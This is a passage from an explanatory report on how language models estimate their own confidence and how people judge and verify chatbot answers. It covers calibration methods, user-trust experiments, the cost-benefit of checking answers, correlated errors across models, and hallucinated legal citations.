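Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A language model first gives each possible answer a raw score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before that step:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence. A developer chooses T by trying different values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gives the best log score.

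Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always assigns 99.9 percent confidence to its choice, and is right 98 percent of the time. Its confidence implies odds of 999 to 1, but the true odds are 49 to 1, so T should be ln 999 / ln 49, or about 1.77. The same T would lower a confidence of 90 percent to about 77 percent. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that adjusting T alone could remove most of the miscalibration in many image classifiers.

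The method needs access to the model's probabilities and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and it takes almost no compute. But when each question has only two options, it never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so a user who checks the 50 least confident answers would find the same errors with or without it. It also works best when there is a short list of possible answers, because in free-form answers a chatbot splits its probability among the many ways to phrase the same fact.

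A value of T that suits one kind of question may not suit another. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, a T above 1 would improve calibration for the one-year margin, where models were overconfident, but worsen it for the 20-year margin, where they were underconfident.

### Comparing repeated answers

A developer without access to the probabilities can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures agreement by meaning and ignores differences in wording. A second model sorts the replies into groups that say the same thing. If p_k is the share of replies in group k, then

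semantic entropy = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

Suppose that out of ten replies, four say "1911", three say "in 1911", two say "it was 1911" and one says "1912". If every wording counts separately, the entropy is 1.28, which suggests a lot of doubt. If the replies are grouped by meaning, nine agree and one differs, and the entropy falls to 0.33. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Their entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three replies, so this method would have flagged them.

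Generating ten replies per question takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the work of sorting them. In the running example, the chatbot would have to produce 10,000 replies to rate 1,000 answers. But the method works on any model, and it needs marked answers only for deciding how much disagreement is too much.

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy identified wrong answers better than entropy based on wording. But comparing repeated answers cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In the SimpleQA test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's repeated answers agreed far more often than they were right. Post-training may make this worse. If it raises an answer's probability from 60 percent to nearly 100, repeated answers will nearly all agree and no longer reveal the uncertainty.

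Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, try to bring out such hidden doubt by having the model approach a question from different angles. Several leading models, when asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, replied "Quasimodo", a character in a novel. A prompt to consider the cathedral's history may bring up real people instead. In their method, one copy of the model proposes such angles and another removes the unsuitable ones. The model then reasons from each remaining angle several times. If the answers conflict, it declines to give a definite answer and explains the conflict. If they mostly amount to "I don't know", it says that it lacks the information.

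This takes even more replies than plain repetition, and it depends on the model proposing an angle that exposes the error. Historical and legal angles, for example, are unlikely to help with an obscure birthday.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also change the reward, so that a model earns more by stating its true chance of being right. In one version, the model gives an answer together with a confidence c and receives

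reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards right answers, and the second subtracts the squared error from the Brier score. A wrong answer at 100 percent confidence now costs a full point, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, stated as certain, earns −0.8 on average. Stated at 10 percent confidence, the same guess earns 0.01.

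The Brier score is proper, so a model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p, as its confidence. Its average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. The first term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating 0 percent confidence.

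In 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with a reward of this kind and reported better calibration without a loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The mathematics guarantees only that accurate confidence earns the highest reward on the training questions, so a model may still misjudge its chances of being right in an unfamiliar field.

Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and it needs many questions with reliable answers. If the answer key marks a random 3 percent of right answers wrong, the model learns to state at most 97 percent confidence, even when it is always right. A chatbot trained with such a key cannot learn to tell answers that are 98 percent likely to be right from those that are 99.9 percent likely.

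### Correcting the stated number

Because models are biased towards their own answers, an application can improve calibration without retraining the model. After the chatbot has answered, the application can start a new conversation, present the answer as if the user had written it, and ask how likely it is to be right. On MMLU this lowered the ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence. The average reductions ranged from 6 to 18 points on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options.

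The method takes one extra request per answer and works with any chatbot. But much of the gain comes from lowering confidence overall. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear separation between the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers, so the new ratings may be more realistic on average but still not help a user decide which answers to check.

Zhao and colleagues identified the ten components inside the model most responsible for high confidence ratings, then either replaced their output with an average or shifted it towards lower confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.49 to 0.11 for one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 for the other.

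The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the model's Brier score was still 0.161, almost exactly what a model would get by being right on a fifth of the questions and stating 20 percent confidence every time. Its confidence may have become nearly uniform. A gentler push gave a higher ECE, 0.06, but a better Brier score, 0.146, perhaps because it preserved more of the difference in confidence between good and bad answers. The strength of the push needs tuning for each model. For the first model, pushing harder than the best setting raised the ECE from 0.11 to as much as 0.17.

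The method in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* uses steering, a controlled change to the model's internal activity, to move the stated confidence on each question towards the probe's estimate. The researchers first measure how far different amounts of steering shift the stated confidence, then apply the amount that should make the two match. On a set of maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04, from 0.35 to 0.03 and from 0.36 to 0.11 for the three models. The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these results range from about threefold to more than tenfold.

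The procedure requires access to the model's internals, many marked answers to fit the probe, and a separate pass in which the model rates its confidence. The researchers averaged 50 of these ratings for each question in the experiment. An application that already had the probe could avoid most of this work by displaying the probe's estimate instead.

The researchers reported calibration only for maths. Steering learned from maths problems also moved stated confidence on other kinds of question, but they did not show that it moved to the right level. One model's stated confidence hardly moved, with its average on MMLU staying between 58 and 69 percent even under the strongest steering in either direction.

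### Setting a threshold for abstention

Once a system has a usable confidence figure, a developer can decide when it should abstain. The developer collects questions with known answers, sorts the system's replies by confidence, and looks for the lowest cutoff above which, say, 98 percent are right. The system then withholds every answer below that cutoff. Because the developer measures accuracy above each cutoff directly, the figure need not be well calibrated, but it does have to rank right answers above wrong ones often enough.

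A cutoff makes a system withhold right answers as well as wrong ones. System B would have to withhold 81 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones. To support a claim of 98 percent accuracy, a developer also needs about 150 marked answers above the cutoff, with no errors among them. Trying many cutoffs on the same questions and keeping the best makes the result look better than it is, so the final check needs new questions.

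An easier option is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than 98 percent sure, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. But DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays despite a similar instruction, so the instruction alone may not be enough.

A confidence cutoff can fail when the questions change. Suppose answers above a cutoff of 95 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time on everyday questions but only 90 percent of the time on questions about tax law. A developer who set the cutoff using everyday questions would expect 10 wrong answers per 1,000, but a tax adviser would get 100. Checking 60 tax answers above the cutoff should be enough to reveal the gap, since the developer would expect about six errors, compared with fewer than one at the everyday rate.

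## How people judge confident answers

Chatbot users seldom see a model's internal confidence, so they judge an answer by features of the text, such as its length, tone and citations, and by what they know of the subject and the chatbot's past answers. In experiments, people use all of these cues, but most are weak guides to accuracy.

### Length, fluency, citations and past experience

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost between the model and the reader. They had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o answer trivia questions, and recorded each model's internal probabilities. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with the model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

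In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better.

In the running example, suppose a user checks the 100 answers they trust least. If trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.59 means the user finds about 3 of the 20 errors, compared with 2 for random checks. Checking the 100 answers with the lowest internal probability, if that probability has an AUROC of 0.75, would find about 7.

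The second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third set of responses had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (an AUROC of 0.54) than with no explanation (0.57). Among people, length may be a fair sign of knowledge, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, but a language model can keep writing about a subject it knows little about.

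Fluency has a similar effect. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people judged the easy ones true more often. The experiment tested legible print rather than fluent prose, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. But a chatbot's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so readers cannot use fluency to tell them apart.

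Citations could be a better cue, because readers can open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Readers therefore learn little from just seeing that an answer has links, especially since the cited pages often fail to support the answer, as Oumi found for Google's AI Overviews.

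People also generalise from what they have seen a chatbot do. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* compares this to expecting a friend who is particular about grammar to write good sentences too. But a model's skills do not go together the way a person's do, and one that solves a hard mathematical problem may still miscount the mugs in a picture. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, whose research the article describes, found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people expect too much of it.

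### Warmth and the decision to check

A friendly tone is another cue with no obvious connection to accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

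When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. However, the estimated effect when the chatbot was right was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may have raised agreement in general. That would do much less harm with a chatbot that is nearly always right. The evidence is also fairly weak, because over all six questions the warm version did not significantly raise agreement or reduce the accuracy of participants' answers.

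Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked. Checking seemed to depend on the person, as 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Visiting more web pages did not make participants more accurate, although consulting another AI tool did. The result for web pages may be specific to these questions, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a human right. The answer key listed 2009, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, a date that many web pages give for Estonia. Someone who checked could easily have become more convinced of the wrong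 date.

Participants also disagreed with the chatbot more when they thought a question was too hard for it, whether its answer was right or wrong. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question too hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

A chatbot's tone does not always affect people in the same way. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report that a polite chatbot made people less likely to fall for its errors on a difficult quiz. Politeness differs from warmth with emojis, so the two results can both be right, but together they give little support to the idea that a plainer chatbot would make its users more careful.

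### Following right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They tested it with seven puzzles designed to bring a wrong answer to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

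In their first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent.

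The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. People who worked alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. Those with a chatbot got 68 percent wrong when it was set to give the wrong answer and 29 percent wrong when it was set to give the right one. The faulty chatbot added about 14 errors per 100 puzzles, and the accurate one prevented about 25. These averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, its effect on the others was about twice as large.

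Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to be shown more wrong answers.

In a second experiment with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed right advice 67 percent of the time and wrong advice 72 percent of the time. Participants without a time limit followed right advice 80 percent of the time and wrong advice 75 percent of the time. Neither group was much more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, and the time limit did not reliably change this difference.

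A third experiment, with 450 participants, was more encouraging. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed right advice more often, at 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent. People can therefore become better at rejecting wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because they may never find out that a date in an answer was wrong.

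### The same behaviour at 98 percent accuracy

About half of the chatbot's answers in these experiments were wrong, compared with 2 percent in the running example. If the user in that example accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the first experiment, they would accept about 908 of the 980 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. They would therefore accept a wrong answer in 1.6 percent of cases. Of the 76 answers they rejected, 72, or about 95 percent, would be right.

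Rejecting answers would then do more harm than good if the user replaced them with their own. When a question has only one right answer, replacing it with a different one always produces an error, so the user would end up with at least 88 wrong answers, compared with 20 for someone who accepted everything. The same habits would be sensible with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, as in the experiment, because about 73 percent of the rejected answers would be wrong.

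Let a be the chatbot's accuracy, and let w and r be the rates at which the user rejects wrong and right answers. Then

share of rejected answers that are wrong = (1 − a) × w / ((1 − a) × w + a × r)

At 98 percent accuracy, most of the answers a user rejects are wrong only if the user is more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. People who opened the chat were 2.8 times as likely to do so in the first experiment, and 5.4 times as likely with rewards and feedback. The table applies the rates from the two experiments to the 1,000 answers.

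| Rates from | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 72 | 4 | 16 | 95% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 122 | 4 | 16 | 97% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 76 | 8 | 12 | 90% |

Doubt is more useful as a reason to check an answer than as a reason to replace it. If the user in the first row looked up all 76 doubtful answers, they would find 4 errors, while checking 76 random answers would find 1 or 2. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much effort they take and how much harm an error would do.

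These rates would probably change with a more accurate chatbot. People who seldom saw an error might accept more answers, both right and wrong, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot than planted ones. The puzzles can also be solved by reasoning, unlike factual questions such as the date of a stranger's birthday. The 95 percent figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast.

The same caution applies to the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people overestimate chatbots. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Participants who had accurately judged a chatbot that did better on everyday questions would still have expected too much here. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for their difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones, because that was measured by AUROC, which does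 not depend on the share of wrong answers.

Experiments with many planted errors can show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and which cues mislead them. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can't settle how readily people should accept answers from a very accurate chatbot, because that also depends on how accurate the chatbot is.

### Hedged wording

If readers judge answers by their wording, a chatbot could help by sounding unsure when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was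 not statistically significant.

Hedging did not solve the problem in that experiment. Yazan and colleagues note that participants with the AI were less accurate overall than those without it, even though they could look things up. This result would be very unlikely with a chatbot that was right 98 percent of the time, unless its users were experts.

People in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also trusted answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of hedges that reflect that confidence, they analyzed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

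This was a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative. Someone who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or might start to ignore them after repeatedly finding that hedged answers were right.

Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions, either. Participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Matched hedges did not improve their choices, because knowing that an answer was doubtful did not tell participants which one was right, and they had no way to look it up.

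Where an accurate chatbot places its hedges matters a great deal. Suppose a hedge makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. If a chatbot with 20 errors in 1,000 answers hedged every answer, its users would reject 2 more wrong answers and 98 more right ones. System B, from the earlier example, had 19 of its 20 errors among its 100 doubtful answers. If it hedged only those 100, its users would still reject about 2 more wrong answers but only about 8 more right ones.

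### Percentages, highlighting and links

A percentage is more precise than a phrase, but it may not help people make more accurate judgments. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict other people's incomes with the help of a statistical model. Showing the model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. Their final predictions were no more accurate, and the researchers suggest that people may have lacked the knowledge to correct the model's errors. A chatbot's stated percentage is also often a poor guide to whether its answer is right, so displaying it could make users trust wrong answers.

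Another problem is that one number or hedge covers many claims in a long answer. Highlighting can direct attention to the claim most likely to be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues gave people an AI search tool for comparing products. Without highlighting, people relied too much on its wrong answers. When colours showed how confident the system was in each piece of information, people spotted many more errors and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures barely changed. This is one of the better results for a design of this kind, but it depends on the colours marking the right passages.

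Whether highlighting helps can depend on what is highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers complete tasks with AI-written code. Highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A low probability may reflect only a choice between equivalent wordings. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked code that a second model predicted a programmer would change.

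Source links can give users a way to find the right answer, which percentages and hedges do not. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The result for sources seems to conflict with the finding that even random citations raise trust. One possible reason is that links reassure people who do not open them and help those who do.

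Many people may not open the links a chatbot provides. In the experiment on warmth, the chatbot's links made up only about 1 percent of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Most of those who checked the answers ran their own searches instead. Searching independently may be better, since a chatbot that has misread the evidence may also cite pages that seem to support its mistake.

### Warnings and prompts to think first

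A general warning about hallucinations is the easiest measure to add, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated genuine, slightly false and badly false answers. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the false answers and had no significant effect on the genuine ones.

At 98 percent accuracy, even a very small drop in people's acceptance of right answers could cancel the benefit of a warning. Of 1,000 answers, 20 would be wrong and 980 right. If the warning made people 20 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers, they would reject 4 more of the 20. If it also made them half a point less likely to accept right ones, they would reject about 5 more of the 980. An experiment with 419 people could easily miss an effect of half a point.

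In the Penn State experiment that McVerry describes, a small warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Each of the 477 participants asked a supposed AI health assistant a question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some saw only the icon, some could press a button to verify the answer, and some had to press it before going on. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, though those who chose to may have been more sceptical to begin with. Because every answer was false, the experiment could not measure whether any of these designs also made people doubt true answers.

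Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on decisions about food. One made people choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

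With a very accurate chatbot, the benefit of thinking first depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a user answers all 1,000 questions before seeing the chatbot's answers, and that their errors are unrelated to the chatbot's. A user who is right half the time would disagree with the chatbot about 500 times, and the chatbot would be right in 490 of those cases. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time would disagree only about 68 times, and the chatbot would be wrong in 19 of those cases. Checking those 68 answers would catch as many errors as checking the 100 that System B marks as doubtful. But the expert would have to answer all 1,000 questions first, which removes most of the reason for asking a chatbot.

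## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Looking up an answer takes time whether or not the answer is wrong, so a user has to weigh that time against the harm the check would prevent on average.

Let a be the chatbot's accuracy, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

(1 − a) × d × L > c

The loss from an uncaught error and the effort of checking can be measured in minutes or money, as long as both use the same unit. If a check takes three minutes and always works, so that d is 1, a user spends 30 minutes on checks for each error found at 90 percent accuracy. Checking is then worthwhile only if the loss from an uncaught error would exceed 30 minutes. This break-even loss rises to 150 minutes at 98 percent accuracy and 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, at 99.8 percent.

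Higher accuracy therefore does justify fewer checks, but the stakes matter at least as much. Suppose that, of the 1,000 answers in the running example, 900 would cost the user 10 minutes if wrong, 90 would cost 5 hours and 10 would cost 500 hours. If each answer has the same 2 percent chance of being wrong, the user can expect these totals:

| Answers checked | Time spent checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
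|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 112 hours | 112 hours |
| All 1,000 | 50 hours | 0 | 50 hours |
| The 100 with the most at stake | 5 hours | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| The 10 with the most at stake | 0.5 hours | 12 hours | 12.5 hours |

Checks can miss errors. If a check catches 90 percent of them, the break-even loss at 98 percent accuracy rises from 150 to 167 minutes. A check can also lead someone to reject a right answer, for example when a popular web page repeats a mistake. If that happens once in 100 right answers and does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, checking 1,000 answers removes 18 errors but adds about 10, which raises the break-even loss to about six hours.

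### How better answers can leave more errors in use

The errors that do harm are the ones that get past any checking. Residual error is the share of all answers that are wrong and that the user still relies on. If the user checks a share v of the answers, chosen at random, then

residual error = (1 − a) × (1 − v × d)

The table follows a user who checks less as the chatbot improves, with three-minute checks that catch 90 percent of errors.

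| Accuracy | Share checked | Residual error | Time spent checking per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2.8% | 40 hours |
| 95% | 10% | about 4.6% | 5 hours |
| 98% | 0% | 2.0% | 0 |

When accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent, the chatbot makes half as many errors, but the user in this example checks so much less that they rely on about 46 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 28. To stay at 28, they would have to keep checking about half of the answers. At 98 percent accuracy, they would rely on at most 20 wrong answers per 1,000, even if they never checked any. The checking rates here are invented, and d, the share of errors that a check catches, may also fall as accuracy rises, because people are worse at noticing rare errors.

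More uncaught errors don't necessarily make the user worse off. At 95 percent accuracy, they rely on about 17 more wrong answers than before but save 35 hours of checking. They are worse off only if an uncaught error loses them more than two hours on average.

The number of questions and the stakes can also change. Someone who asks 2,000 questions of a chatbot that is right 98 percent of the time, and checks none of the answers, will rely on 40 wrong ones. That is more than the 28 they relied on when they asked 1,000 questions of the worst chatbot in the table. If trust also leads them to ask about more important things, so that an average error loses them two hours instead of one, their expected loss grows from 28 hours to 80. But they also get 1,960 right answers, many of them to questions they might never have looked up.

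### Spending checks on the doubtful answers

A user who knows how confident the system is in each answer can use that figure, p, in the rule instead of the average accuracy, and check when (1 − p) × d × L is greater than c. This works only if the confidence is calibrated. If a chatbot states 99 percent confidence in answers that are right 90 percent of the time, the user will calculate a break-even loss of 300 minutes when it is really 30. They will skip every check on answers where an error would waste between half an hour and five hours, although those checks would save time on average.

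Informative confidence also reduces the time spent per error found. Of System B's 20 errors, 19 are among its 100 doubtful answers. Checking those 100 at three minutes each takes about 16 minutes per error found, compared with 150 minutes when checking answers at random. Checking the other 900 answers to find the one remaining error would take 45 hours.

Suppose every uncaught error wastes an hour of the user's time. If the user knows only that the chatbot is right 98 percent of the time, checking an answer takes longer, on average, than it saves, so they check nothing and lose 20 hours to errors. With System B, they spend 5 hours checking the doubtful answers and lose one hour to the remaining error, a saving of 14 hours.

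If a chatbot's confidence reliably shows only which answers are more likely to be right, the user can check the least confident answers first and stop when finding an error takes more time than catching it is worth.

### Asking a second model

Many people check a chatbot's answer by asking another chatbot the same question. This takes seconds, so c is close to zero, but d depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

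Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared error = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models err on 10 and 5 percent of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.5 percent of those claims. If the worse model shared all of the better one's errors, both would be wrong on 5 percent, and checking with the worse model would reveal none of the better one's errors.

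The same formula works for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models always give the same answer. The table applies it to 1,000 such questions and two models that are each right 98 percent of the time. The two middle rows use measured correlations. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of open models, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports 0.46 among 15 commercial and open models on a mix of fairly easy tests.

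| Correlation between errors | Chatbot's errors exposed | Chatbot's errors hidden by agreement | Disagreements to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 29 |
| 0.46 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 21 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The counts are only illustrative, because the correlations come from tests on which the models made more errors, but they suggest that disagreement is a good reason to check. With a correlation of 0.25, a user who looked up the 29 disputed answers would find about 15 errors, spending about six minutes for each error found. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the models' errors were unrelated. In that case, an answer that both models gave would be wrong about once in 2,400 cases, and a three-minute check would be worthwhile only if an error wasted more than 120 hours. With a correlation of 0.25, such an answer is wrong about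 once in 180 cases, and the threshold falls to about nine hours.

Larger panels of models don't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if nine independent judges of the same quality agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since a single model was right only about 68 percent of the time.

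Models also tend to pick the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were both wrong chose the same answer 87 percent of the time on questions about Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of those questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

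In Chen's test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 7.7 percent of the easier questions wrong. All 15 models missed the same 3.3 percent, so on more than two-fifths of the questions Opus missed, no other model was right either. That 3.3 percent is only 16 questions, though, and some of them may have faulty answer keys.

Checking an answer with a second model from another developer may help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found that the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. But about half of that overlap would have occurred by chance, because the models made so many errors. At a 2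 percent error rate, chance overlap almost disappears, so a less correlated partner could make more difference. *HalluScore* (2026) found that models from one family hallucinated on largely the same questions, with overlaps of 60 to 70 percent. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35 percent, partly because it hallucinated on fewer questions.

Asking the same model again is not a reliable check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 replies from GPT-4.1 to hard science questions. When at least 40 of the 50 agreed, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the model's answers overall.

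A user can expose some shared errors by also asking about the opposite claim, an idea Gorbett and colleagues tested. If a model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" true, one answer must be wrong. But if it labels only the false statement true, its answers don't contradict each other, and the more consistent a model is, the more of its errors take this form.

Agreement between models is much better evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected academic references from ten models and used software to look them up in three databases. Only 16.5 percent of the titles cited by just one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4 percent of those cited by two models and 95.6 percent of those cited by three or more. Two models seldom invent the same title, but they can easily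 choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question. For references, however, a database lookup is a better check than a second model, and it took a median of 1.2 seconds.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers who cite invented cases skip a similar check, even though they have a lot to lose. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit with a free tool for looking up whether a cited case exists.

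If a lookup takes one minute of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it costs $5. In October, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the database's US entries involving lawyers and found a median payment of $3,000 among those that included a payment. If courts always noticed an invented case and imposed that payment, the lookup would be worth its cost whenever more than one citation in 600 was invented. If they noticed only one invented case in ten, the threshold would be one in 60. Naser tested models that were not required to search, and they invented between 11 and 57 percent of their academic references. Legal research tools that search real cases should do far better, but even on these assumptions their rate would have to be below 2 percent before skipping the lookup made sense.

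The $3,000 figure is a rough guide to the loss. Only 158 of the 587 entries recorded a payment above $1, but the $3,000 leaves out suspensions, lost clients and damaged reputations. The largest total was about $110,000, in an Oregon case whose briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to the ABA Journal.

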